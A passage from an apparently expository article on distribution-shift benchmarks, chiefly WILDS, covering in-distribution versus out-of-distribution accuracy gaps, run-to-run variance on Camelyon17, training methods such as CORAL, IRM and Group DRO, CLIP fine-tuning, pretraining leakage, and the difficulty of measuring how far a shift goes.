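| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 11.9 (mixed-to-test) |
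| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 6.0 (train-to-train) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 25.9 (train-to-train) |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 26.0 (train-to-train) |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 (train-to-train) |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | 3.5 (train-to-train) |
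| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | |

These figures come from networks that were standard at the time but are small by current standards, and better results were possible even then. In an earlier competition on the RxRx1 experiments, the top entrants were almost perfectly accurate on the same test batches. They used more elaborate networks, fuller image data, labels for some of the test images, and knowledge of how the treatments were laid out.

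The gaps also can't be ranked, because the metrics and baselines differ. The choice of metric alone can change the size of the gap. On iWildCam, macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

On FMoW, average accuracy fell by 6.7 points between images from before 2013 and images from 2016 onwards, while accuracy in the worst region fell by 26.0 points. The worst region changed between the two periods. In Africa, the model was right 69.1% of the time on the earlier images, well above its accuracy in Asia, Europe or the Americas, but only 32.3% of the time on the later ones. Testing across regions without the change in years would not have revealed this drop.

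The gap also depends on which validation data developers use to tune their models. Koh and colleagues chose their models' settings and stopping points on OOD validation data, even for the ID scores, and said this made the gaps slightly too small. But on Camelyon17, choosing on ID validation data instead widened the gap from 22.9 to 32.9 points, raising the ID score from 93.2% to 98.7% and lowering the OOD score from 70.3% to 65.8%.

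The mixed-to-test gap for Camelyon17 is much smaller. Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They expected training on more slides from that hospital to raise accuracy further, so the 11.9-point gap is probably too low. The paper's experiments support estimates of 11.9, 22.9 and 32.9 points for the same dataset.

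### Differences between training runs on Camelyon17

The ten Camelyon17 runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples, but their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. This much variation makes it hard to say which of two models is better.

If two models both vary by $\sigma$ from run to run, and an evaluator averages $n$ independent runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

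$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 6.4$, the standard error of the difference is 9.1 points for one run of each model, 5.2 for three runs and 2.9 for ten. As a rough rule, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so even with ten runs of each model, a lead of less than about 6 points is weak evidence. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 82 runs of each model.

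Submissions to the WILDS leaderboard need ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most other datasets. Ten runs are enough to detect large differences between methods but not small ones, such as the 1.9 points between ERM and one of the robust training methods in the paper. A method that clearly leads at the test hospital also might not lead under a milder or stronger shift.

The spread does not come from having too few test patches. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to check this. For a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, Jordan subtracts the variance that would appear if a model's errors on different examples were independent:

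$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is the error rate on the whole test set, $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the model gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are across training runs. The remainder estimates how much the models really differ on data of that kind. The variance of a single $\mathrm{err}_i$ is at most 0.25, so independent errors on Camelyon17's 85,054 test patches could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points. Almost all of the 6.4 points must therefore come from real differences between the trained models, at least on tissue like that on these ten slides.

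Jordan found a weaker form of the same pattern in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but did not test Camelyon17. Across 1,000 networks, the real standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own validation images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Accuracy also varied much more on two other shifted test sets than on unshifted ones, and Jordan could not explain why.

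*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes the spread on Camelyon17 to underspecification, which means that many different rules for spotting tumours fit the images from the training hospitals. Only some of these rules also work at the fifth hospital.

Koh and colleagues doubted that this was a general problem in WILDS. Excluding CivilComments and Amazon, they found that scores varied by similar amounts in both tests, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points ID and 2.6 points OOD. But their choice of validation data affects this comparison. When they used ID validation data to select Camelyon17 models, the standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 5.2 points to 0.1, while that of the OOD scores was still 4.9. These models performed nearly identically at the training hospitals but very differently at the new one, as underspecification predicts.

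So some of the runs produce good models, but data from the training and validation hospitals can't reliably identify them. A little labelled data from the test hospital might. In some of its experiments, *Predicting is not Understanding* set aside 1% of the test patches, fewer than 1,000, and found a correlation of 99.87% between models' accuracy on those patches and on the test set. However, this is no longer domain generalization, because it requires labelled patches from the test hospital.

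The variation remains across different kinds of model. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model still left the results highly variable.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same type of network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) instead of five, and chose the final model using ID data. The model's accuracy was 96.6% at the training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. The result at the fifth is well within the spread from 2021. The result at the fourth is lower than the 84.9% that Koh and colleagues reported. A lower figure is expected when data from that hospital isn't used to choose the model, but one model isn't enough to tell how much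 of the difference is due to this.

Not every shift produces such unstable scores. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) repeated training with different random seeds for five models on three tabular datasets. The confidence intervals for repeated runs overlapped in all but four of 90 measurements. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the task, and a few trial runs will give a first estimate.

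### The datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also examined several real shifts that they did not include in the benchmark. The reasons varied.

One dataset recorded pedestrian stops by New York police under the city's stop-and-frisk policy. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any machine-learning version of it, and used the records only as an example of data from biased policing. The model's performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the disparities.

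The target drop was not large, despite the large difference in difficulty. Simply comparing each group's results with the average would have made this look like a serious distribution shift. A shortage of data did not cause the poor results either, because the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of the biased policing itself.

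WILDS also considered a genomics task, predicting where two regulatory proteins attach to DNA in different types of cell. Models generally performed worse on new cell types than on familiar ones. However, the researchers could not train a model that worked on all the cell types at once, even when the training data included every type. The difficulty also varied a lot depending on which cell types they held out. They left the task out of the benchmark because they could not separate the effect of the shift from these other problems.

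The driving dataset BDD100K gave the opposite result. Changes of driver, weather, time and location caused no substantial drop in performance when models identified which kinds of object appeared in a road scene. Earlier studies of the same dataset had found drops under the same kinds of shift when models located or outlined objects. Koh and colleagues speculate that shifts reduce performance more on these harder tasks.

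The Amazon task in WILDS tests models on reviews from new reviewers. The WILDS paper also reports results for new product categories and later dates in Amazon reviews, and for new users and later dates in Yelp reviews. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops in accuracy.

Selecting for large drops makes sense for a benchmark meant to help people develop better methods, since a shift that does little harm leaves little to improve. But this means the average gap across WILDS doesn't estimate how much real shifts reduce accuracy on average. The paper gives only examples of the omitted datasets, not a count of all the shifts its authors considered, so readers also can't work out what share of those shifts reduced accuracy. The choice of the most distinctive hospital for the Camelyon17 test set is a second selection of this kind.

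The study by Calderon and colleagues gives some idea of how much selection can matter. For each of their seven language tasks, they used every domain as both a source and a target, rather than keeping only the difficult pairs. They measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models. The table shows F1 scores, in points, on four of the tasks for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that they trained on each source domain.

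| Task | Average drop over all pairs | Largest source drop |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Answering questions | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Judging sentiment about particular features | 23.9 | 35.3 |

Reporting only the worst pair for each task would give a drop of 13.9 points for sentiment, where the average was 3.0, and 6.0 points for question answering, where the shift usually caused almost no drop. On the last task, the typical drop was also large. These averages don't estimate the drop in real use generally, because Calderon and colleagues could include only domains with enough labelled data to train on.

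## Comparing training methods and pretrained models on WILDS

In the original WILDS paper, Koh and colleagues tested whether three training methods, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, could reduce these drops. All three use the domain label of each training example, which ERM ignores.

### What the three methods add to ERM

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features that the network's last layer computes for different domains. For two hospitals $a$ and $b$, let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the average features, and let $C_a$ and $C_b$ be the covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. Up to scaling, CORAL minimizes

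$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\left(\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \lVert C_a - C_b \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A feature that measured pinkness would have different averages at two hospitals with different dyes, so the penalty discourages the network from using it.

The paper that introduced the red and green digits also introduced IRM (invariant risk minimization), which adds a penalty if the best linear classifier built on the model's features differs between domains. Colour predicted the label more reliably in one training domain than in the other, so the best classifier would give colour more weight in that domain, and features that encode colour would incur the penalty. Features that encode only a digit's shape would avoid it, because shape predicts the label equally well in both domains.

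Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in the worst domain. With $n_d$ training examples from domain $d$, it looks for

$$\min_f \; \max_d \; \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i \in d} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Group DRO suits subpopulation shift, where the worst training domain is also a test domain. On Camelyon17, however, it gives the most weight to the hardest of the three training hospitals, which may not resemble the test hospital.

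The table gives the OOD scores that Koh and colleagues reported in July 2021, in each dataset's official metric.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | not run | not run | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
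| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets, and some of the other methods did far worse. CORAL beat ERM only slightly on iWildCam. The one clear gain over ERM was on CivilComments, the only pure subpopulation shift, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

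Much of that gain probably came from giving rare groups more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on CivilComments to their own implementation, which trained the network on more examples from the minority domain. Later in 2021, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM for the same task on a balanced mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.6%. Group DRO beats that baseline by 3.4 points instead of 14.

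Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found much the same on DomainBed. They compared nine methods, including these four, on seven datasets and trained 45,900 networks. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times so that the error bars would include variation from the random search. Well-tuned ERM averaged 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, a set of object pictures in four styles. The best earlier results were 84.5% and 65.5%. Some of the improvement came from using a larger network than most earlier work. But the other eight methods had the same networks and tuning budget, and ERM still performed about as well as they did.

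Careful tuning matters on WILDS too. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, which studied iWildCam and FMoW soon after the benchmark's release, found that minor changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. A paper that tunes its own method but copies ERM's score from 2021 may therefore report a gain that ERM would also have shown with similar tuning.

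CORAL and IRM might also fail for a more basic reason. Both are designed to find one prediction rule that holds in every domain, but *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right rule can differ between domains, as it might for the metal roofs in PovertyMap.

Jiang and colleagues train a separate classifier for each training domain. Given a set of unlabelled images from a new domain, their method measures how close the images' style is to that of each training domain, then averages the outputs of the closest domains' classifiers, giving more weight to nearer ones. They report higher accuracy on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam that they regrouped by location. The results on the regrouped version can't be fairly compared with official WILDS scores. The method also needs images from the test domain before it can make predictions.

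### Choosing a model without looking at the test domain

Every method here has settings to choose, such as $\lambda$ or the point at which to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose them. They tested three ways:

- Hold back some data from every training domain and pick the model that does best on it. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
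- Leave out one training domain at a time, train on the others, and score the model on the one left out. Pick the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from a common pool.
- Pick the model that does best on data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

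On DomainBed, in-distribution (ID) validation led to better test results than out-of-distribution (OOD) validation. Koh and colleagues found that for their baseline models on WILDS, OOD validation did as well or better. They suggest that the number and variety of domains may explain the disagreement, along with differences in procedure. On PACS, a DomainBed dataset, a developer whose test domain is sketches might have to validate on cartoons or photos, which may be poor guides to performance on sketches. Most WILDS datasets have many more domains, and their validation domains are more like the test domains.

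Even so, OOD validation performance can be a poor predictor of test performance. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between the two on iWildCam, even though the dataset's validation and test cameras are picked at random from the same pool. It also found that developers need to select models separately for each metric, since the model with the best accuracy may not have the best macro F1.

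Oracle selection can greatly inflate a score when results vary between runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On Camelyon17, where the standard deviation is 6.4 points, a developer who ran ERM ten times and kept the run with the highest test accuracy could expect to report about 80% instead of 70%, with no improvement in the method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported oracle results for comparison, they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not use test accuracy to decide when to stop training. With unlimited access, a developer could train on the test domain.

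Knowledge of the test domain can also influence the choice of settings less openly, if researchers consider only settings they already know work there. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommend testing each trained model on several domains at once, because one choice of settings can't suit every domain's peculiarities. They tried this on NICO++, a collection of photographs whose domains are contexts such as grass, water and dim light. On three of its domains, oracle selection beat ID validation by 1.26 points when each test domain had its own choice of settings, and by 0.72 points when all three had to share one. On the other three, the advantage fell from 0.49 points to 0.10. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so it lacks this protection.

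### Adding unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Hospitals routinely accumulate slides and satellites photograph everywhere, but the labels have to come from pathologists and surveyors. In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. They left out Py150, because code completion data is always labelled, and RxRx1, because unlabelled data is not usually available for that task.

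The comparison covers three families of methods. The first makes features from labelled and unlabelled data similar. CORAL and DANN are two such methods. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two sources apart and penalizes the network when that classifier succeeds.

In the second family, self-training, the model learns from labels it assigns to the new data. Pseudo-Label updates these labels continually. FixMatch also trains the model to give a heavily altered copy of an image the same label as a lightly altered one. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" model to completion on the labelled data, then trains a "student" on the labels the teacher assigns to the new data.

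The third family pretrains the network on the unlabelled data with a task that needs no labels. For images, SwAV trains the network to put altered copies of the same picture into the same cluster. For text, the network learns to fill in hidden words.

The table shows OOD results on three image datasets. Every row except the first is for a model trained with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images.

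| Training | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra data | not run | 58.7 | 44.0 |

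On Camelyon17, augmentation alone added 11.2 points, but it included random colour changes, so this gain relies on knowing that staining varies. SwAV added another 9.4 points and cut the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. The unlabelled images came from the test hospital for Camelyon17 and from the test years for FMoW. For iWildCam, they came from 3,215 other cameras, and no method improved on ERM on that dataset.

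Noisy Student did well on the first two datasets and FixMatch did not, although both train on the model's own predictions. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that continually updating those predictions from the start of training, as FixMatch does, may hurt performance.

No method beat ERM on the other five datasets. On PovertyMap, GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA, every method scored lower than ERM on average, and on the two text datasets they scored about the same. The successful methods depend on altering an image without changing its label. There is no equally well-developed way to do this for molecules or text, and cropping a wheat photograph can cut off the boxes the model is supposed to find.

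Sagawa and colleagues checked that their code worked by testing it on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, where all the methods except CORAL beat ERM. Success on this test, the usual one at the time, therefore did not predict success on WILDS. The extra images did contain useful information, since with their true labels ERM gained 23.9 points on FMoW and 11.8 on iWildCam (last row of the table).

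### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on WILDS from different years are comparable if they use the official split and the same metric. Most of the recent gains on iWildCam and FMoW come from starting with a better pretrained model, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the task, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". Developers can also fine-tune CLIP by continuing its training on labelled images.

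Ordinary fine-tuning tends to overwrite what CLIP learned in pretraining. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this with SAE-FT. Before fine-tuning, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks CLIP's internal representation of an image into recognizable features such as "ladder" or "red paint". During fine-tuning, they penalize the use of features that the model did not use before, but let the strength of the old ones change. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, instead penalize changes in the model's predictions on altered images.

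The highest recent figure for Camelyon17 is 95.4%, dated July 2024, but it is second-hand, from Wizwand's online results table *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*. The entry lists a self-supervised vision transformer as the method and DenseNet-121, a different kind of network, as the classifier, so it is unclear which network produced the score.

| Date | Model | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | iWildCam (macro F1) | FMoW (worst-region accuracy) |
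|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | ERM, Koh and colleagues | 70.3 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| December 2021 | Best method with unlabelled data, Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| 2023 | Large CLIP model, fine-tuned with captions (FLYP) | | 46.0 | |
| July 2024 | Highest entry listed by Wizwand | 95.4 | | |
| 2025 | Mid-sized CLIP model, Yuan and colleagues | | 39.3 (split uncertain) | |
| May 2026 | Mid-sized CLIP model, zero-shot, Morelli and colleagues | | 11.0 | 18.7 |
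| May 2026 | The same model, ordinary fine-tuning | | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| May 2026 | The same model, SAE-FT | | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| September 2026 | ERM from scratch, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* | 67.3 | | |

Pretraining made more difference than the choice of fine-tuning method. With ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP beat the 2021 baseline by 4.6 points on iWildCam and 7.9 on FMoW. SAE-FT added about 2.5 more points on each. On iWildCam, it beat the next-best method by 1.0 point, less than its standard deviation of 1.6 across three runs. On FMoW, a much simpler penalty on any change in the features did just as well.

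Models with higher ID scores usually have higher OOD scores too, but on iWildCam the fine-tuned CLIP model improved almost entirely on the new cameras. Its ID score was 47.2, compared with the 2021 score of 47.0. On FMoW, even the best score in the table is well below the 58.7% that ERM reached in 2021 with labels from the test years.

These comparisons are easy to get wrong, as with the results from Yuan and colleagues. Their model had an accuracy of 78.3% on photographs from new cameras and an F1 score of 39.3. The 2021 model had an accuracy of 71.6% and a macro F1 of 31.0, so comparing the new accuracy with the old macro F1 would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also describe a test set of 60,029 images from 91 cameras, while the official one has 42,791 images from 48, so they may not have used the official split.

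Their baselines also differ from those in the 2026 paper. For ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP network, Yuan and colleagues report an OOD F1 of 22.3, while Morelli and colleagues report 35.6. For CaRot, another fine-tuning method, Yuan and colleagues report 37.2 and Morelli and colleagues report 29.2. These differences are larger than the gains either paper reports for its own method over the best competitor, so a ranking from one paper is weak evidence about which method is best.

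Some researchers leave CLIP unchanged and adapt a small added part to each new domain at test time. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports improvements over an earlier method of this kind, with bigger gains for a smaller CLIP model than for a large one. On iWildCam, macro F1 improved by 5.1 points with the smaller model and 2.1 with the larger one. On FMoW, the gains were 3.1 and 0.3 points.

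In pathology, developers more often start from models pretrained on tissue images. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained a linear classifier on the features of each of eight pretrained models at one Camelyon17 hospital and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. Koyun measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. CLIP, the only model without pathology training, and PLIP, a pathology model of similar design, had the lowest scores. Koyun drew 20,000 patches per hospital and made new splits, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

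The same experiments measured calibration, or how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. More training labels from the first hospital generally improved calibration at the second. In tests where the definition of the positive class also changed between hospitals, more labels often made calibration worse.

Getting the official data has become harder. The September 2026 work in the table loaded Camelyon17 from a copy on Hugging Face because the WILDS download server was unreachable, and confirmed that the copy has the same split sizes as the official data. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) used the same copy and checked it against the official software.

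### When pretraining may include the test domain

In domain generalization, the test domain has a weight of zero in the training mixture. For a network trained from scratch, this can be checked against the list of training hospitals or cameras. The weight is unknown for CLIP, because its pretraining images came from the internet and could include pictures from the test cameras or very similar ones. The official split still controls which images are used for fine-tuning, but it no longer determines which domains are new to the model.

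CLIP's low zero-shot scores on iWildCam and FMoW suggest that it did not simply memorize labelled test images. It could still have benefited from seeing similar pictures in pretraining, because the features it learned from them might become useful only after fine-tuning connects them to the right labels.

Yu and colleagues looked for such a benefit in networks pretrained on ImageNet, using DomainBed-style datasets. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and so relies more on the pretrained features. If a model's success on the test domain came mainly from the training domains, full fine-tuning should do better. On Office-Home, linear probing scored 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two scored about the same when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%). On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet's pictures, fine-tuning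 scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining leaks information about the test domain. The result fits that explanation, but fine-tuning can also damage useful features. Morelli and colleagues found that CLIP kept only 19% of its original features after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Linear probing could therefore do better than fine-tuning even if the pretraining data contained nothing from the test domain.

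The safest remedy is to train every model from scratch. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* does this in its Camelyon17 comparison and excludes foundation models because their pretraining differs in scale and supervision. Many datasets are too small for training from scratch, so Yu and colleagues propose a compromise, self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With one such set of weights, fine-tuning on Office-Home again beat linear probing, by 57.3% to 43.4%. When Yu and colleagues re-evaluated ten methods under the new rules, the ranking changed.

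This remedy removes the labels but leaves the images, so a network may still have seen the test domain. It also excludes CLIP, because its training captions often name what is in the picture. Testing at a different hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Koyun says leakage is impossible when the training and test hospitals differ, which is true of the patches used to train the linear classifier. But the underlying pathology models had already been trained on up to 3.1 million slides, and the choice of hospitals in Camelyon17 doesn't affect which slides those were.

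Critics of banning pretrained models from the test usually object that developers deploy such models, so the test would measure models nobody uses. Yu and colleagues accept much of this objection and warn that training from scratch could leave a large gap between evaluation and deployment. A hospital choosing between two products doesn't care whether the accuracy comes from pretraining or from the training method.

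However, the hospital needs to know the accuracy on its own future slides, which no model has seen. If pretraining included the public test slides, or others from the same laboratory, the benchmark score will overestimate that accuracy. Slides collected after the model's pretraining would give a fairer test, but pathologists would have to label a new set for each generation of models.

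## Why the degree of a real-world shift is hard to set or measure

To plot accuracy against staining, an evaluator would need slides that differ in staining but in nothing else that affects the model. The slides would have to cover several levels of staining between the two extremes, with enough labelled patches at each level to measure accuracy.

Measuring how accuracy changes with the degree of shift takes many labelled examples. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the time at two neighbouring degrees of staining. Measuring the difference with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 3,200 independent examples at each degree, so a curve covering five degrees takes 16,000. Tumour detection would need more, because patches from the same slide resemble one another. Examples for the severe end of the curve are especially hard to collect because, as Li and colleagues note, strongly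 shifted data are usually very rare in the real world.

### Hospitals, cameras and wheat fields

All five Camelyon17 hospitals use the same pair of dyes. But according to *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025), slight differences in the dyes and the staining procedure are enough to change the colours. The hospitals can also differ in how they scan slides and in which patients they treat. For example, *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that most patients at two of the three training hospitals had cancer at stage pN1, while nearly half at the third had reached pN2, a later stage of spread to the lymph nodes. The stage depends on the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes and correlates with other visible features of the tumour.

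Moving from one hospital to another can therefore change the slide colours and the disease together. An evaluator could limit the comparison to patients at the same stage, but each hospital has just ten annotated slides, so few would remain, and the scanners might still differ. There is also no hospital halfway between two others, because it would have to be halfway in colour, scanning and patients at once.

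In iWildCam, some of the features that vary between cameras help the model identify animals. Gao and colleagues point out that some cameras are in dry Kenyan savanna and another is in a leafy Guatemalan forest. The habitat helps identify the animal, since wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, but the number of trees in the background is not generally informative. An evaluator who varied the background while keeping the mix of species constant would have to show elephants in a Guatemalan forest. For training, Gao and colleagues cut animals out of photographs and pasted them only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. This gave a macro F1 of 36.5 on new cameras, compared with 33.3 for the best alternative they tested.

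Even a laboratory that tries to hold conditions constant can fail to isolate one factor. In RxRx1, the cells in one batch may multiply because of a stronger growth medium or because of a change in the activity of certain genes, which is the kind of effect the model is supposed to detect. Koh and colleagues observe that such batch effects often cannot be separated from the biology.

GlobalWheat comes closest to a graded series of shifts. The University of Queensland photographed wheat at one site in Gatton, Australia, on six dates in the 2015 season, using the same kind of equipment, a tractor, each time. The sessions can therefore be ordered by date. The table shows accuracy for the model trained on European images and the one trained on a mixture that included the test sessions.

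| Date in 2015 | Growth stage | Test images | European training | Mixed training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | After flowering | 11 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 September | After flowering | 8 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 5.1 |
| 15 September | Filling | 7 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 October | Filling | 15 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 8.2 |
| 9 October | Filling to ripening | 15 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| 14 October | Filling to ripening | 15 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 3.9 |

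The gap goes up and down with no clear trend. With 7 to 15 test images per date, much of this variation could be chance. In the session of 8 September, 88% of the images contain no wheat heads, and each of those scores either 0% or 100%. Other things also changed between dates. For example, one full session has 39 labelled heads and another has 3,680. The dates don't measure distance from the training data either, because the European images cover every growth stage.

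Two of the Kansas sessions allow a cleaner comparison because they share a date, site and kind of equipment but differ in growth stage. The European model scored 48.9% on one and 48.7% on the other, but two points are too few to draw a curve.

### When two shifts combine

The effect of even a well-isolated factor on accuracy may vary. On FMoW, for example, the gap between regions is large only on the later images. The table shows ERM's accuracy in all five regions.

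| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

Accuracy dropped by an average of 5.7 points in the four regions outside Africa, but in Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. If the effects of time and region were additive, accuracy in Africa would have fallen only to about 63%.

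Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period. They point out that Oceania also has few training images but had no comparable drop in accuracy, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. They saw compounding in PovertyMap as well, but not in Amazon, where the differences between reviewers were similar whether or not the reviewers were new. An accuracy curve for one factor can therefore depend on where the evaluator fixes the others, and there is no general rule for how much.

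### Blending two test sets

It is tempting to create an intermediate shift by mixing familiar and unfamiliar test data. On Camelyon17, the standard model scored 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. If a share $\lambda$ of the test patches comes from the fifth hospital, the expected accuracy is

$$A(\lambda) = (1-\lambda) \times 93.2 + \lambda \times 70.3$$

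An equal blend gives (93.2 + 70.3)/2, or 81.75%, which anyone can calculate without running the model again. The score for any other blend is also a weighted average of the two original scores.

The blend changes how many patches have shifted, but each patch still comes from either a training hospital or the fifth one, so none has half the difference in staining. A model that loses accuracy at the slightest change in colour and one that fails only at extreme colours could have the same accuracy on both sets, and therefore on every blend. Adding the fourth hospital, where accuracy is 84.9%, doesn't help, because the 82.8% from equal parts of all three sets is also just an average.

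Macro F1 and some other metrics are not averages over examples, so a blend need not fall on the line. It still contains no examples of a milder shift. (Mixing the training data is a different experiment, because it produces a new model.)

### Measuring the distance between domains

An evaluator who can't set the degree of a shift might try to measure it afterwards. One common approach is to train a classifier to tell two domains apart. The evaluator takes equal numbers of patches from two hospitals, trains the classifier on some of them, and finds its error rate $e$ on the rest. The distance is

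$$d = 2(1 - 2e)$$

If patches from the different hospitals look identical, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate $e$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If the classifier is always right, the distance is 2. Computing the distance requires no tumour labels, only the name of the hospital each patch came from.

The trouble is that it stops rising once the domains are easy to tell apart. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, prove a limit on the accuracy of any such classifier, and the reason for the ceiling follows from it. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability densities of an image $x$ at the two hospitals. The best possible accuracy is

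$$\frac{1}{2}\int \max\{p(x), q(x)\}\,dx$$

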